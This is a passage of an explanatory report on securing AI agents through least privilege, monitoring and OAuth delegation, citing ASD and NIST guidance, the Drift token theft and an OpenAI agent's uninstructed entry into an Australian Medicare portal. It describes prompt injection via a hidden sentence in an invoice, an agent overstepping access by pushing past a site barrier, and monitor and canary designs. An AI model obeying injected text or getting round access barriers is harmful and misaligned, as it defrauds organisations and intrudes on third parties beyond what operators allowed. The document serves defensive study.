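An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it deploys an agent. One item is to limit entitlements to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed. Maria's agent would have access only to this week's approved invoices and their suppliers, could perform only the five operations that payment requires, and would lose its access after Friday's run. If only its operations were limited, the agent could still pay an invoice from last year.

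ASD and its partners also want an agent to receive extra rights for a sub-task and lose them as soon as the sub-task is finished. In the earlier notation, the fixed set G becomes a sequence of small sets G₁, G₂, …, Gₖ, one for each of the k sub-tasks. Maria's agent would then be unable to make payments while it was opening invoices, so the hidden sentence could not trigger one during that step. This protection is partial because the sentence stays in the text the model works from, and the agent may still act on it after receiving permission to create payments.

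The agencies warn against checking entitlements only when a system starts. In one scenario, a customer support agent relies on stored authorisation decisions, and an attacker who has compromised a scheduling component uses those decisions to reach account-management functions. The agencies recommend that a central policy decision point check identity and authorisation at every request, and that agents present fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. This is stricter than NIST's zero trust document, which allows an evaluation made "sometime recently".

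The joint guidance is less consistent about roles. It says that static role checks often miss the context of an agent's decisions, yet it also recommends role-based identity management. An organisation could reconcile the two by using the role to set an upper limit on the agent's permissions and a rule to narrow them for each request, but the guidance does not explain how to write that rule.

### A procurement agent as confused deputy

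The guidance illustrates the confused deputy with an agent much like Maria's:

1. An organisation deploys an agent to manage procurement approvals and communicate with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and evaluates those permissions only at initial deployment.
2. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions.
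3. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow.
4. Through that tool, the attacker sends carefully crafted requests and exploits the agent's privileges to modify contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do.
5. The audit logs show a trusted agent at work, so they look legitimate and the organisation is slow to detect the fraud.

Several of the agencies' recommendations would interrupt this sequence. If staff kept an approved list of tools and regularly verified each version, they might catch the compromised tool at step 3. Narrower permissions would reduce the damage at step 4, perhaps by removing access to contracts. But an agent that manages procurement approvals needs some power to approve payments.

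For that remaining permission, the agencies rely mainly on people. They say agents should get human approval before taking high-impact actions, and system designers or operators should decide which actions need it. For moderate-stakes actions, the agencies suggest approval by several agents instead. That would protect poorly here, because the other agents already trust the procurement agent and could all accept the same false output.

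In another scenario, an agent that installs software patches has broad write access to the file system. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. AC-6(8) is meant to prevent this fault, since the agent runs at higher privilege than the person instructing it. The agencies' more specific remedy is to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved it.

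### Agent identities and the missing inventory

ASD and its partners recommend making each agent a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates, and keeping a trusted registry that binds each identity to authorised roles. Operators should periodically compare the registry with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key that is not in it. This could catch sub-agents that some agents create by themselves to handle part of a job.

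To ensure non-repudiation, the agencies recommend mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates. But neither end can later prove to an auditor what the other sent, because both hold the keys that protected the messages. The agencies also recommend signed commands, which come closer to the standard in AU-10. However, they do not specify who should sign, and only Maria's own signature would show that she approved the payment.

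The guidance contains no instruction to determine exactly what an agent can reach before granting it access, and to revisit that inventory as its access changes. Larry Kovalsky, an engineering director at the security vendor Netskope, described this as the guidance's core instruction and called it a named federal security requirement. The nearest equivalents in the guidance are the registry of agents, the list of approved tools, and regular audits of changes to identities and privileges.

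These would not list everything an agent can reach. The registry might show that Maria's agent exists, and the tool list might show that it uses the finance system, but neither would show an old administrator password in a shared folder. Kovalsky's proposal is still sensible. He describes how access grows when an agent inherits permissions from a system it connects to, when a developer adds a tool, or when someone grants broad access because it is quicker to set up. Each change may look reasonable to the person who makes it, but nobody examines the agent's total access.

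### What the overlays change

Each overlay in NIST's project adapts the existing control catalogue, SP 800-53, to a particular technology or use. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that overlay writers can select controls, modify them, add guidance, and fill in the blanks that the catalogue leaves to each organisation. For instance, an overlay for agents could add AC-6(8), which no baseline includes, and require weekly reviews under AC-6(7).

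NIST plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems (several agents that coordinate their actions) and AI developers. ExecutiveGov's article on the project's August 2025 concept paper gives the example of an agent that serves as an office assistant, creating calendar entries and streamlining workflows.

There is no draft of either agent overlay. The latest text is an annotated outline from January 2026, in which NIST (2026) covers predictive AI, using equipment maintenance and job applicant screening as examples. NIST intended to publish full drafts of the first two volumes by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, a quarter that ended in June. The volume on agents comes last, and NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October, lists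 nothing later than the January outline, so NIST appears to have missed the June target.

The outline does mention agents in its entry on AC-6. The table goes through that entry sentence by sentence.

| Draft text on AC-6, in paraphrase | What it adds | What it leaves open for agents |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation authorises the minimum access that users, services, models and pipelines need for the system's assigned functions | Names models and pipelines as well as users and services | Need still depends on a function that someone has assigned |
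| Least privilege applies to people, to non-human identities such as services and AI agents, and to data access throughout the model's life | Names AI agents | Treats an agent like a service whose behaviour is fixed |
| Organisations consider unique identities for training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents, and restrict service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources | Connects identity with least privilege and limits accounts by resource | Asks organisations only to "consider" unique identities, and sets no limits by operation or time |
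| The access that people and non-human identities need will change over the life cycle | Accepts that needs change | Does not explain who adjusts the permissions or how quickly |

All of this is in the control's discussion, which explains a requirement without adding to it. NIST has marked no change to the requirement itself. The life cycle in the last row covers training, deployment and maintenance. An administrator could adjust permissions between those stages, but the needs of Maria's agent can change from one invoice to the next.

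The outline has even less on identity and audit. It lists neither AU-10 nor any controls from the catalogue's identification and authentication family. It proposes AU-2 on event logging, AU-6 on reviewing audit records, and SA-8(22) on accountability and traceability, but only by name. NIST may still consider the omitted controls necessary, since it says the list is incomplete and assumes that organisations have already implemented the moderate baseline. But the outline doesn't specify what an agent's log should record. NIST plans separate work on how logging should change for AI, which could lead to an update of its log-management guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

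### Starting narrow when needs are unknown

Neither project offers a method for working out N, the permissions a task will need, before the task begins. NIST's outline acknowledges only that needs change. ASD and its partners reduce the problem by advising organisations to begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks. They also recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw them. Their guidance says an agent should stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain.

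This is reasonable for ordinary shortfall. After a few weeks of supervised payment runs, Maria's administrator would know that invoices sometimes refer to credit notes and could add permission to read them. A good record is weaker evidence about attacks, since an agent can handle a thousand honest invoices correctly and still follow a malicious instruction in the first doctored one. The administrator also can't rely on the agent to stop when uncertain, because the hidden sentence reads like a routine instruction and the agent may follow it without any sign of doubt. A denied request is a more reliable trigger for human review because the policy engine issues the denial without consulting the model.

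Sorting tasks by risk can also miss a harmful action within a task that seems low-risk. In August, ASD (2026) described a news report about an AI assistant asked to book gym classes. The assistant reserved classes beyond the permitted timeframe and removed another customer from a waiting list, a change it could not undo. Few people would have classed booking a gym session as high-risk. A permission to book that excluded changes to other people's places would have prevented the removal. The guidance elsewhere recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and this case suggests that classifying actions works better than classifying tasks.

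Neither project is binding. ASD and its partners present their measures as general recommended practices. NIST says organisations are not required to use the overlays and may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. US agencies have firmer obligations from other sources, such as their SP 800-53 baselines and the White House budget office's memorandum M-22-09, which directed them to meet specific zero trust goals by the end of fiscal year 2024.

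### Whether agencies can comply

The best independent evidence concerns zero trust in general. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, released *Cybersecurity* on 18 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026), the auditors compared the zero trust plans of 22 civilian agencies with selected federal guidance and found that 17 had not fully addressed that guidance as of August. *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (Bracken, 2026) identifies the other five as the Social Security Administration, the General Services Administration, and the departments of Labor, Transportation and Veterans Affairs. That title somewhat overstates the result, because GAO assessed plans, and a complete plan does not prove that the controls work.

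One gap was incomplete identification of actors and assets. An agency with that gap would struggle to keep a reliable registry of AI agents, let alone list what each one can reach. Officials blamed shortages of staff and money, among other causes. Greg Bird of CISA was more positive. A day after GAO's release, he told a conference that 90% of the agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had begun implementing zero trust and were well on their way. Both accounts can be true, since an agency can start with an incomplete plan.

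Figures on agents themselves come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Survey Finds Federal Agentic AI Trust Gap* reports a poll by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, and Kovalsky cites a poll that Netskope sponsored. MeriTalk ran a third poll with Billington CyberSecurity, on zero trust and cyber risk.

| Vendor survey (2026) | Who paid | What respondents reported |
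|---|---|---|
| ExecutiveBiz, on 105 federal IT and security decision-makers | Booz Allen Hamilton | 58% said their agencies had deployed or were piloting agents; 28% were highly confident of fielding them securely; 22% said their organisations had not settled who is accountable for an agent's failure |
| Kovalsky, on 275 federal civilian and defence IT and security leaders | Netskope | 11% said AI was fully integrated into their zero trust architecture; 24% had high or complete visibility into AI activity through software interfaces |
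| MeriTalk, on federal cyber security leaders | General Dynamics Information Technology and Horizon3.ai | 23% said zero trust was operational across the enterprise |

All of these results are self-reported, and a company that sells security products or services benefits when agencies feel unprepared. The Booz Allen figures are still worrying. Even if every highly confident respondent worked at an agency with agents, at least 30% of the sample would work at such an agency and lack high confidence in their ability to secure the agents. None of the surveys tested whether an agency could limit an agent's permissions by resource, operation and time.

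### The cost in usefulness

Narrow permissions make agents less useful. People want agents because they can work out for themselves how to do a job, and an agent that stops at every unplanned step may save little time. ASD and its partners accept this drawback and put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. They suggest that organisations consider eliminating low-value repetitive processes before giving them to an agent. The repetitive, well-defined tasks they consider suitable are also the ones where N is easiest to list, and a conventional script could do some of them.

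However, people can sometimes predict what an agent will need to do even when they can't predict what it will read. Greatwood, the vendor executive writing in FedScoop, gives the example of an agent that summarises documents for an acquisition specialist. It may need to read only one dataset, whatever the documents contain. A script could not write the summaries, but narrow permissions would barely reduce the agent's usefulness. Greatwood calls this approach "bounded autonomy", in which controls outside the AI system block any action beyond set limits. It works well when someone can set those limits in advance.

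The objection is much stronger for open-ended work, such as Maria's dispute with a supplier. If the agent can read only the files someone predicted it would need, it may miss the letter that decides the dispute. A better compromise is to let it read widely within the case but restrict what it can change or send. Reading widely is safe only if the agent cannot pass on what it finds, so the agencies list sending data out of the network among the actions that should require approval. Maria's agent could read two years of correspondence and draft a settlement, but she would send it and release the payment herself.

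## Incidents: stolen agent tokens and agents acting without authority

The procurement and patching agents in the joint guidance are hypothetical, but real agents have been involved in two different kinds of failure. In August 2025, thieves used access tokens belonging to Drift, a sales chat agent, to copy data from its customers' systems, though the agent itself did nothing wrong. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a non-public part of an Australian government website, although nobody had told it to.

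### The Drift tokens

Salesloft, a sales software company, makes Drift, an AI chatbot that many companies run on their websites. Customers used OAuth tokens to connect Drift to Salesforce, where they keep records of their own buyers, and to services such as Google Workspace. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, reports that Salesloft confirmed that attackers got into its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole those tokens.

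Google's investigators found that the thieves used the tokens against Salesforce customers from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. They told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Kovalsky makes the stronger claim that the attackers took data from more than 700 organisations.

The thieves used the tokens to copy records including support cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities, according to ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025), a notice from Thailand's national computer emergency team. They wanted further credentials, such as keys to Amazon's cloud service and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Support cases are a likely place to find these because people asking for technical help sometimes paste keys into their messages. The security company Wiz reports that the thieves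 also opened a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August through Drift's email integration.

Google said the thefts did not involve any vulnerability in Salesforce (Krebs on Security, 2025). Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were valid. The thieves were impersonating Drift, so a customer's records would attribute the copying to Drift. Each customer had agreed to a continuing connection between Drift and its systems, but nobody at the customer had approved an export of its support cases.

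Customers also depended on Salesloft to tell them that something was wrong. On 20 August, twelve days after the first known thefts, Salesloft announced a security issue in Drift and urged customers to re-authenticate the connection, which would invalidate the existing tokens. Krebs on Security notes that the announcement did not indicate that attackers had already stolen tokens. Google published its warning six days later.

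### Scope, lifetime and key binding

Drift's needs were easier to predict than those of Maria's invoice agent. A chatbot that talks to website visitors and passes the promising ones to a salesperson might need to look up an account or add a contact, but it probably would not need to export a company's whole history of support cases. Kovalsky says the tokens carried the same broad, rarely revisited access that Drift used for its own workflows. If so, the thieves used excess permissions, those in G but not in N, and a narrower scope would have kept them out of much of what they took.

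A narrower scope would not have protected the records Drift used. A limit on how many records it could read at a time might have helped, because a chatbot looks up one account at a time and a thief wants all of them. Customers could not easily have imposed either limit on their own, because a vendor usually decides which permissions its product requests, and the customer accepts or declines the whole set. Hundreds of customers might each have found the request reasonable, while Salesloft came to hold a collection of tokens worth far more to a thief than any one customer's.

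Shortening only the access token's lifetime does little against a thief who also has the refresh token, and these thieves took both kinds. An access token opens a service directly and often expires within hours. A refresh token usually lasts much longer, and a program uses it to get new access tokens without asking anyone to log in again.

If the thieves took the credentials by the end of June, the credentials still worked at least 39 days later, when the first known misuse occurred on 8 August. If they took them at the start of March, the gap was more than five months. A refresh token with a fixed life of 30 days would have expired before August in either case. Attackers who still had access to Salesloft's systems could have come back for newer tokens, so a short lifetime would have made misuse harder but might not have prevented it. A customer judging token lifetimes should count from the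 spring, although *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026), an analysis for the security vendor Darktrace, dates the start of the attack to early August.

Binding each token to a cryptographic key would probably have helped the most, provided that Salesloft kept the keys separate from the tokens. A copied token would then have been useless without its key.

Once the theft was known, Google revoked the Workspace tokens and disabled the integration, and Salesforce and Salesloft revoked Drift's tokens and removed the app from Salesforce's marketplace. This stopped the tokens from working, but it did not cancel any Amazon key that a thief had already found in a support case. Wiz advised customers to replace the credentials of every application connected to Drift, including applications unrelated to Salesforce.

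Salesloft reported an intrusion into its development platform, which is hard to reconcile with Kovalsky's claim that nobody had to breach Drift itself. But he is right that the attackers did not need to manipulate the chatbot. The same data would have been stolen even if the agent had followed its instructions perfectly, because anyone who held the tokens could use its standing access.

### The Medicare portal

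In the Australian case, the problem was the agent's own conduct. On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got into a private portal of statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI, the model was searching for answers during an evaluation and saw no personal health records (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

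OpenAI found out about the Medicare access in August, while reviewing training incidents after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had detected that intrusion itself. On 16 July it disclosed that it had found and contained an autonomous agent in its infrastructure, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare access on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, by email to a publicly available address. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October.

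The agent could connect to the internet, presumably to look things up, but it wasn't permitted to see the private statistics. Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, citing The Guardian, reports that the agent met a digital barrier on the government's site and tried to get past it without being told to. When the finance system denied Maria's agent the credit-note records, the result could have been an unpaid invoice or an overpayment. A more persistent agent may treat such a denial as another obstacle to finding the answer.

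Least privilege also assumes that whoever assigns a task is entitled to grant the access it needs, which was not true in this case. The agent may well have needed the private statistics to find its answer, which would put them in N. But only the Australian government, not OpenAI, had the right to put them in G.

Australian officials seem to have had no way to tell that an agent had acted, let alone which one. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. The useful evidence was in OpenAI's own records and was hard to find even there. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide. Anthropic told the hearing that it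 had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no comparable Australian case.

People at OpenAI started the evaluation, but Kwon said the models had accessed the sites in ways that nobody had directed. A complete record would therefore link the portal to the agent and the agent to whoever launched it, but would contain no human decision to enter the portal. OpenAI still accepted responsibility. An organisation can be responsible for an agent's action that nobody there approved, and a rule that ties every action to a human authorisation has to allow for cases where there was none.

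Kwon said the notice was late because OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. It now intends to tell affected parties even when it has only partial information. It also monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed OpenAI to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than the earlier twelve weeks, but the alarm evidently did not stop the agent from getting in.

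### What counts as a control incident

Ten days after the hearing, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations, such as OpenAI, that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. The practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA said it particularly had in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards.

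The agencies define a control incident by three conditions:

- One or more agents take significant actions.
- The actions are uninstructed, meaning that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take them.
- The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures, explicit or implicit, that the operator imposed to define the task's scope or to ensure human oversight.

A near-miss is an event that fell short of this but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

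Under the second condition, the agencies count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker directed it. Suppose Maria's agent uses an old administrator password that it found in a shared folder. If it was following an instruction hidden in an invoice, the attack is the primary cause and the agencies would not treat the event as a control incident. If it used the password on its own initiative to reach a credit note, they would. The finance system would log the same password and operation in both cases, so an investigator would also need a record of what the agent had read to tell them apart.

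The Drift theft falls outside the definition because no agent did anything uninstructed. The Medicare access seems to fit, but the definition refers to limits imposed by the operator, and the Australian government imposed the barrier on the portal. To meet the definition, OpenAI's agent must also have broken a limit set by OpenAI. An implicit limit is enough, and most people would assume that a company does not want its model entering private government systems. The agencies clearly meant to include such cases, because they give the compromise of a third party's system as an example.

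The definition realistically includes implicit policies, since no operator can write down everything an agent should leave alone. But this makes it less useful for prevention, because a policy engine may not deny a request that breaks an implicit policy.

To prevent such incidents, NIST, NSA and CISA first recommend least privilege and telling the agent the task's scope and restrictions. They also recommend limiting network access to an approved list where possible, and routing it through a monitored gateway. More unusually, they advise operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

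### Monitoring layers and the identity objection

The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies recommend monitoring an agent at four layers. The last column applies these layers to the Medicare case.

| Layer | What the operator watches | What it might have revealed on 18 June |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent's reasoning and outputs | Why the agent went on after it met the barrier |
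| Harness | The software that gives the model its tools | Each request to the portal, including failed ones |
| Host | The machine on which the agent runs | Programs it started and files it saved |
| Network | Traffic to and from that machine | A connection to an Australian government site |

Operators should also prevent agents from interfering with the monitors or their logs, and should place "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent goes outside its boundary. After an incident, they should stop the agent's run, pause similar agents and revoke any credentials the agent accessed. Before restarting, they should check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded steps.

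In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Ariel Parnes (2026), co-founder and chief operating officer of the security vendor Mitiga, argues that the four layers leave out the most useful evidence. Parnes objects that the agencies include no layer for identities and tokens, and that their intended audience doesn't include the organisations an agent breaks into.

The first objection is correct about the list of layers but too strong if it means that the agencies ignored identity. They include credential management among the basic preparations, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that they refer readers to a separate NIST report on protecting identity tokens. Following their advice to revoke the credentials an agent accessed also requires some record of those credentials. But they do not make that record a separate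 layer that shows which identity the agent presented to each service and what permission it relied on.

Salesloft could have monitored its Drift chatbot at all four layers in August 2025 and seen nothing unusual, because the thieves presented the stolen tokens to Salesforce themselves. The evidence would have been in records of token use. The agencies were writing about control incidents, not thefts from deployed products like Drift. But an agent under evaluation can also find a token and use it, and the operator would then need the same records.

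NIST's work lends Parnes some support. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), announced on 2 November, reports on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. They wanted stronger governance of the accounts, credentials and permissions that agents use, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also wanted containment to be based on what an agent is authorized to reach, since isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to many connected services. NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide, and MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, where Drift would belong, and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, which would cover the Medicare portal.

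Companies do not need to wait for the update. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises them to pull their logs now and check whether they can reconstruct an agent's instructions, tools, credentials, external contacts and approvals. Of these, the four layers are least likely to capture credentials and approvals.

Parnes is right about the audience, but the agencies did not forget affected outsiders, if that is the claim. In one of the ten practices, on coordinating with affected parties, the agencies ask operators to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with their responders. In another, they ask operators to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents.

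All of this advice is for the operator, however. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, could not have reported an intrusion it had not noticed, and it would not have known which company to contact. If OpenAI had followed the notification practice promptly, the government would have heard in August, but it could not have heard in June because OpenAI did not know then either. The practices are also voluntary. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the hearing it would welcome such a rule.

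### Limits on an agent that reads the open web

In Maria's dispute with a supplier, letting the agent read widely but restricting what it could change or send was a reasonable compromise. The same restrictions would not have protected the Medicare portal, because the breach there consisted of reading.

A strict list of approved sites would have prevented the access if the government's site was not on it. But if the task was to find Australian health statistics, that site is one of the first anyone would approve. A list of whole sites does not distinguish between their public and private pages. OpenAI could in principle have listed individual pages, but an outsider often cannot tell which pages the owner considers private, particularly when the owner's barrier is weak.

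Developers have a more reliable option in training and evaluation, because they choose the tasks. OpenAI could have given the agent saved copies of the public pages instead of a live connection. The agent could not then have reached the portal, provided that the closed environment held. This approach loses some realism, since an agent that practises only on saved pages learns less about the live web. It also does not help an organisation that deploys an agent to find things nobody has found in advance.

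It was up to the government to set the remaining limit. Kwon told the hearing that Australian organisations should invest more in safeguards for their websites. This is sound advice, though awkward coming from the company whose agent got in. A portal that reliably refuses anyone without permission protects equally against any company's agent, regardless of what the developer forgot to forbid. Such a check could not have protected Drift's customers, because Salesforce did check the tokens and they were valid.

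## OAuth delegation: showing which agent acts and for whom

A valid access token shows a service that someone granted access, as Drift's tokens did even when thieves presented them. It also shows which agent is acting, and for which person, only if the organisation issues it that way. OAuth, the protocol behind Drift's tokens and many other connections between online services, has a standard way to name both in one token. Several extensions limit what such a token allows or make it harder to misuse.

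### Four roles and one consent

OAuth has four roles. The resource owner can grant access, and the client is the program that requests it. The authorisation server issues tokens, and the resource server checks them before it returns data or performs an operation. For Maria's invoice agent, the client is the agent's software, the authorisation server is her organisation's login system, and the resource server is the finance system. Maria acts as the resource owner, although the invoices belong to her employer and she can pass on only the access her employer gave her.

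Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the July edition of the rules for connecting agents to tools, sets out how a client gets its first token. In Maria's case it would go like this:

1. The agent contacts the finance system without a token. The finance system refuses, and replies with directions for finding its authorisation server and, ideally, the scopes (permissions) that the request needs.
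2. The agent opens Maria's browser at the authorisation server and states which scopes it wants and for which service.
3. Maria logs in there, so the agent never sees her password. She reads the list of scopes and approves it.
4. The authorisation server sends a code back through the browser. The agent trades the code for an access token, and uses a secret it generated in step 2 to prove that it is the program that started the request.
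5. The agent attaches the token to every request it makes to the finance system.

An authorisation server normally records that Maria approved these scopes for this client. In ordinary OAuth, that record is the nearest thing to a human decision behind the agent's actions. But Maria only gave the agent permission to create payments in general, and she may not have seen any of the invoices when she did so.

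### Proving which agent is running

An OAuth client ID often identifies a software product. If the organisation runs fifty copies of the invoice agent for fifty employees, all fifty may share one ID and one secret, and the finance system can't tell them apart. SPIFFE, which NIST lists among the standards for its agent project, gives each running program its own identity, a name made up of the organisation's domain and a path such as "agents/invoice-agent-7".

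SPIRE, the software that implements SPIFFE, issues the identity without a password. An administrator first registers a description of the program, such as the account it runs under and the package it came from. When the agent starts, it requests its identity from the SPIRE component on the same machine. SPIRE uses the operating system to identify the program making the request. If the program matches the registered description, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate or signed token and renews it before it expires. The developer therefore has no secret to leave in a configuration file. The Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, is extending this kind of identity to programs that work across several systems.

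SPIFFE proves that the expected program is running in the expected place, but not which instructions the language model is following. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) points out that two agents built on the same model can behave very differently if their standing prompts differ, and that current identity frameworks cannot express the difference. An agent's identity also stays the same after it reads a doctored invoice, even if the invoice changes how the agent behaves.

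### One token that names both

The invoice agent now holds one token about Maria and another about itself. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), published as RFC 8693, is an IETF standard that predates today's agents and defines how a program can exchange the two tokens for a third. The agent sends the authorisation server Maria's token as the subject token, its own as the actor token, and the service and scopes it wants. The server validates both tokens and applies its own policy. Maria's token can include a "may_act" field that names the invoice agent as eligible to act for her, so the server can reject another program that obtained her token.

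If the server agrees, it issues a signed token. Decoded, and with invented names, the contents might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "login-server",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent-7" },
  "aud": "finance-system",
  "scope": "invoices.list invoices.read suppliers.read payments.create invoices.mark_paid",
  "exp": 1793959500
}
```

| Field | What it means | In this token |
|---|---|---|
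| iss (issuer) | The server that issued and signed the token | The organisation's login system |
| sub (subject) | The person for whom the work is done | Maria |
| act (actor) | The program doing the work | Her invoice agent, by its own name |
| aud (audience) | The service that should accept the token | The finance system and no other |
| scope | The permitted operations, separated by spaces | The five that paying an invoice requires |
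| exp (expiry) | The last moment of validity, in seconds since the start of 1970 | 10:05 UTC on Friday 6 November 2026 |

If the server issues this token at 10:00, the agent can create payments in Maria's name until 10:05, and the finance system can identify the agent as the one acting. The scope matches the five permissions predicted in the earlier example, with no excess if the week's invoices are straightforward. A request to change a supplier's bank details fails because no scope covers it.

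### When the log shows only Maria

If the agent sends Maria's token without an actor token, delegation is impossible under RFC 8693 and the result is impersonation. The new token would look the same but have no "act" field. Jones writes that a program impersonating someone is "indistinguishable" from that person within the rights the token covers. When the agent uses this token to pay supplier 118, the finance system's log records that Maria created a payment of $4,200 at 10:02. With delegation, the log can record that invoice-agent-7 created the payment for Maria.

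The agent's name can also get lost in other ways. An authorisation server that receives both tokens may still, under its own policy, issue one that names only Maria. The finance system also has to copy the actor into its log, and older software may not do this.

Jones notes that an authorisation server can limit an impersonating program's access by scope or time, or to a single use. Maria's agent could therefore satisfy least privilege while impersonating her, but an auditor would still be unable to tell its payments from hers.

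Many organisations don't exchange tokens at all. Members of the OpenID Foundation group reported that private equity firms let AI assistants log in with a partner's credentials to review acquisition documents, and that insurers let agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The group did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check these reports, but they are consistent with NIST's complaint about credential sharing. The group called giving agents separate identities its most important recommendation.

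### What the extensions add

Ordinary scopes are coarse. The scope "payments.create" covers a payment of any size to anyone. Rich Authorization Requests let the client ask for a structured permission instead, and the authorisation server can copy it into the token:

```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "supplier": "118",
  "amount": "4200.00",
  "currency": "USD"
}]
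```

The finance system can now refuse a payment of $4,300, or one to supplier 119. Someone has to define the type "supplier_payment" and program the finance system to enforce its fields. For forty approved invoices, software could use the organisation's records to fill in forty such entries before the agent opens any of the documents.

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) protects against the use of stolen tokens. The agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With each request, the agent sends a small signed proof stating the request's address, type and time, and the finance system checks that the signature matches the fingerprint. A thief who copies only the token cannot produce this proof. Drift's tokens needed this kind of key binding. It does not protect against prompt injection,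 because a misled agent still has its key and signs the fraudulent request itself.

Transaction tokens carry the context of a request through an organisation's internal systems. When Maria's agent asks for a payment, the finance system may call a supplier database, a fraud checker and a bank gateway. Without a shared record, the bank gateway may receive only a transfer request from the finance system. A transaction token, issued when the agent's request enters the internal systems, records who started it, on whose behalf, and details such as the invoice number. Each internal service passes the token on and can check its own step against it. Transaction tokens are designed for services within one trust domain, meaning systems that all accept the same token issuer.

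The identity assertion grant helps when the next service belongs to another organisation. Suppose Maria's organisation stores scanned documents with an outside company that runs its own authorisation server. Normally Maria would also have to consent at that server. With the grant, her employer's identity provider (the system that handles staff logins) signs a statement about her, addressed to the storage company's server, and the agent exchanges it there for an access token. Her employer can then control centrally which services its agents can use. But Maria no longer sees a consent screen, so the recorded decision is an administrator's policy, and she may not know the agent has access.

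AuthZEN standardises the request that a gateway sends to a policy engine. The request contains the subject, action, resource and context, and the engine returns yes or no. For example, a gateway could check whether invoice-agent-7, acting for Maria, may create a payment to supplier 118, given that the account number came from an email attachment. Because the request format is standard, an organisation could replace its policy engine without rewriting every gateway. The organisation still decides what the rules are.

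| Extension | Status in 2026 | What it does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Rich Authorization Requests | Published IETF standard since 2023 (RFC 9396) | Who supplies the right amount and payee |
| DPoP | Published IETF standard since 2023 (RFC 9449) | Misuse by the agent that holds the key |
| Transaction tokens | IETF draft; not yet widely implemented in March, according to the OpenID Foundation group | Calls to another organisation's systems |
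| Identity assertion grant | IETF draft, already in use in an extension to the Model Context Protocol | Whether the employee agreed |
| AuthZEN | OpenID Foundation specification | What the policy should be |

NIST considers tightly scoped, audience-restricted tokens possible with existing standards, and the first two rows support that. The less mature extensions matter when one system passes work to another.

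### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents will meet OAuth through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a program called an MCP server gives agents access to a tool or data source. Authorisation is optional in MCP. For developers who support it over the web, the July 2026 edition has several firm requirements:

- The authorisation server must implement OAuth 2.1.
- In each token request, the client must name the MCP server with which it intends to use the token.
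- The MCP server must check that the token was meant for it, and must not accept or pass on any other token.

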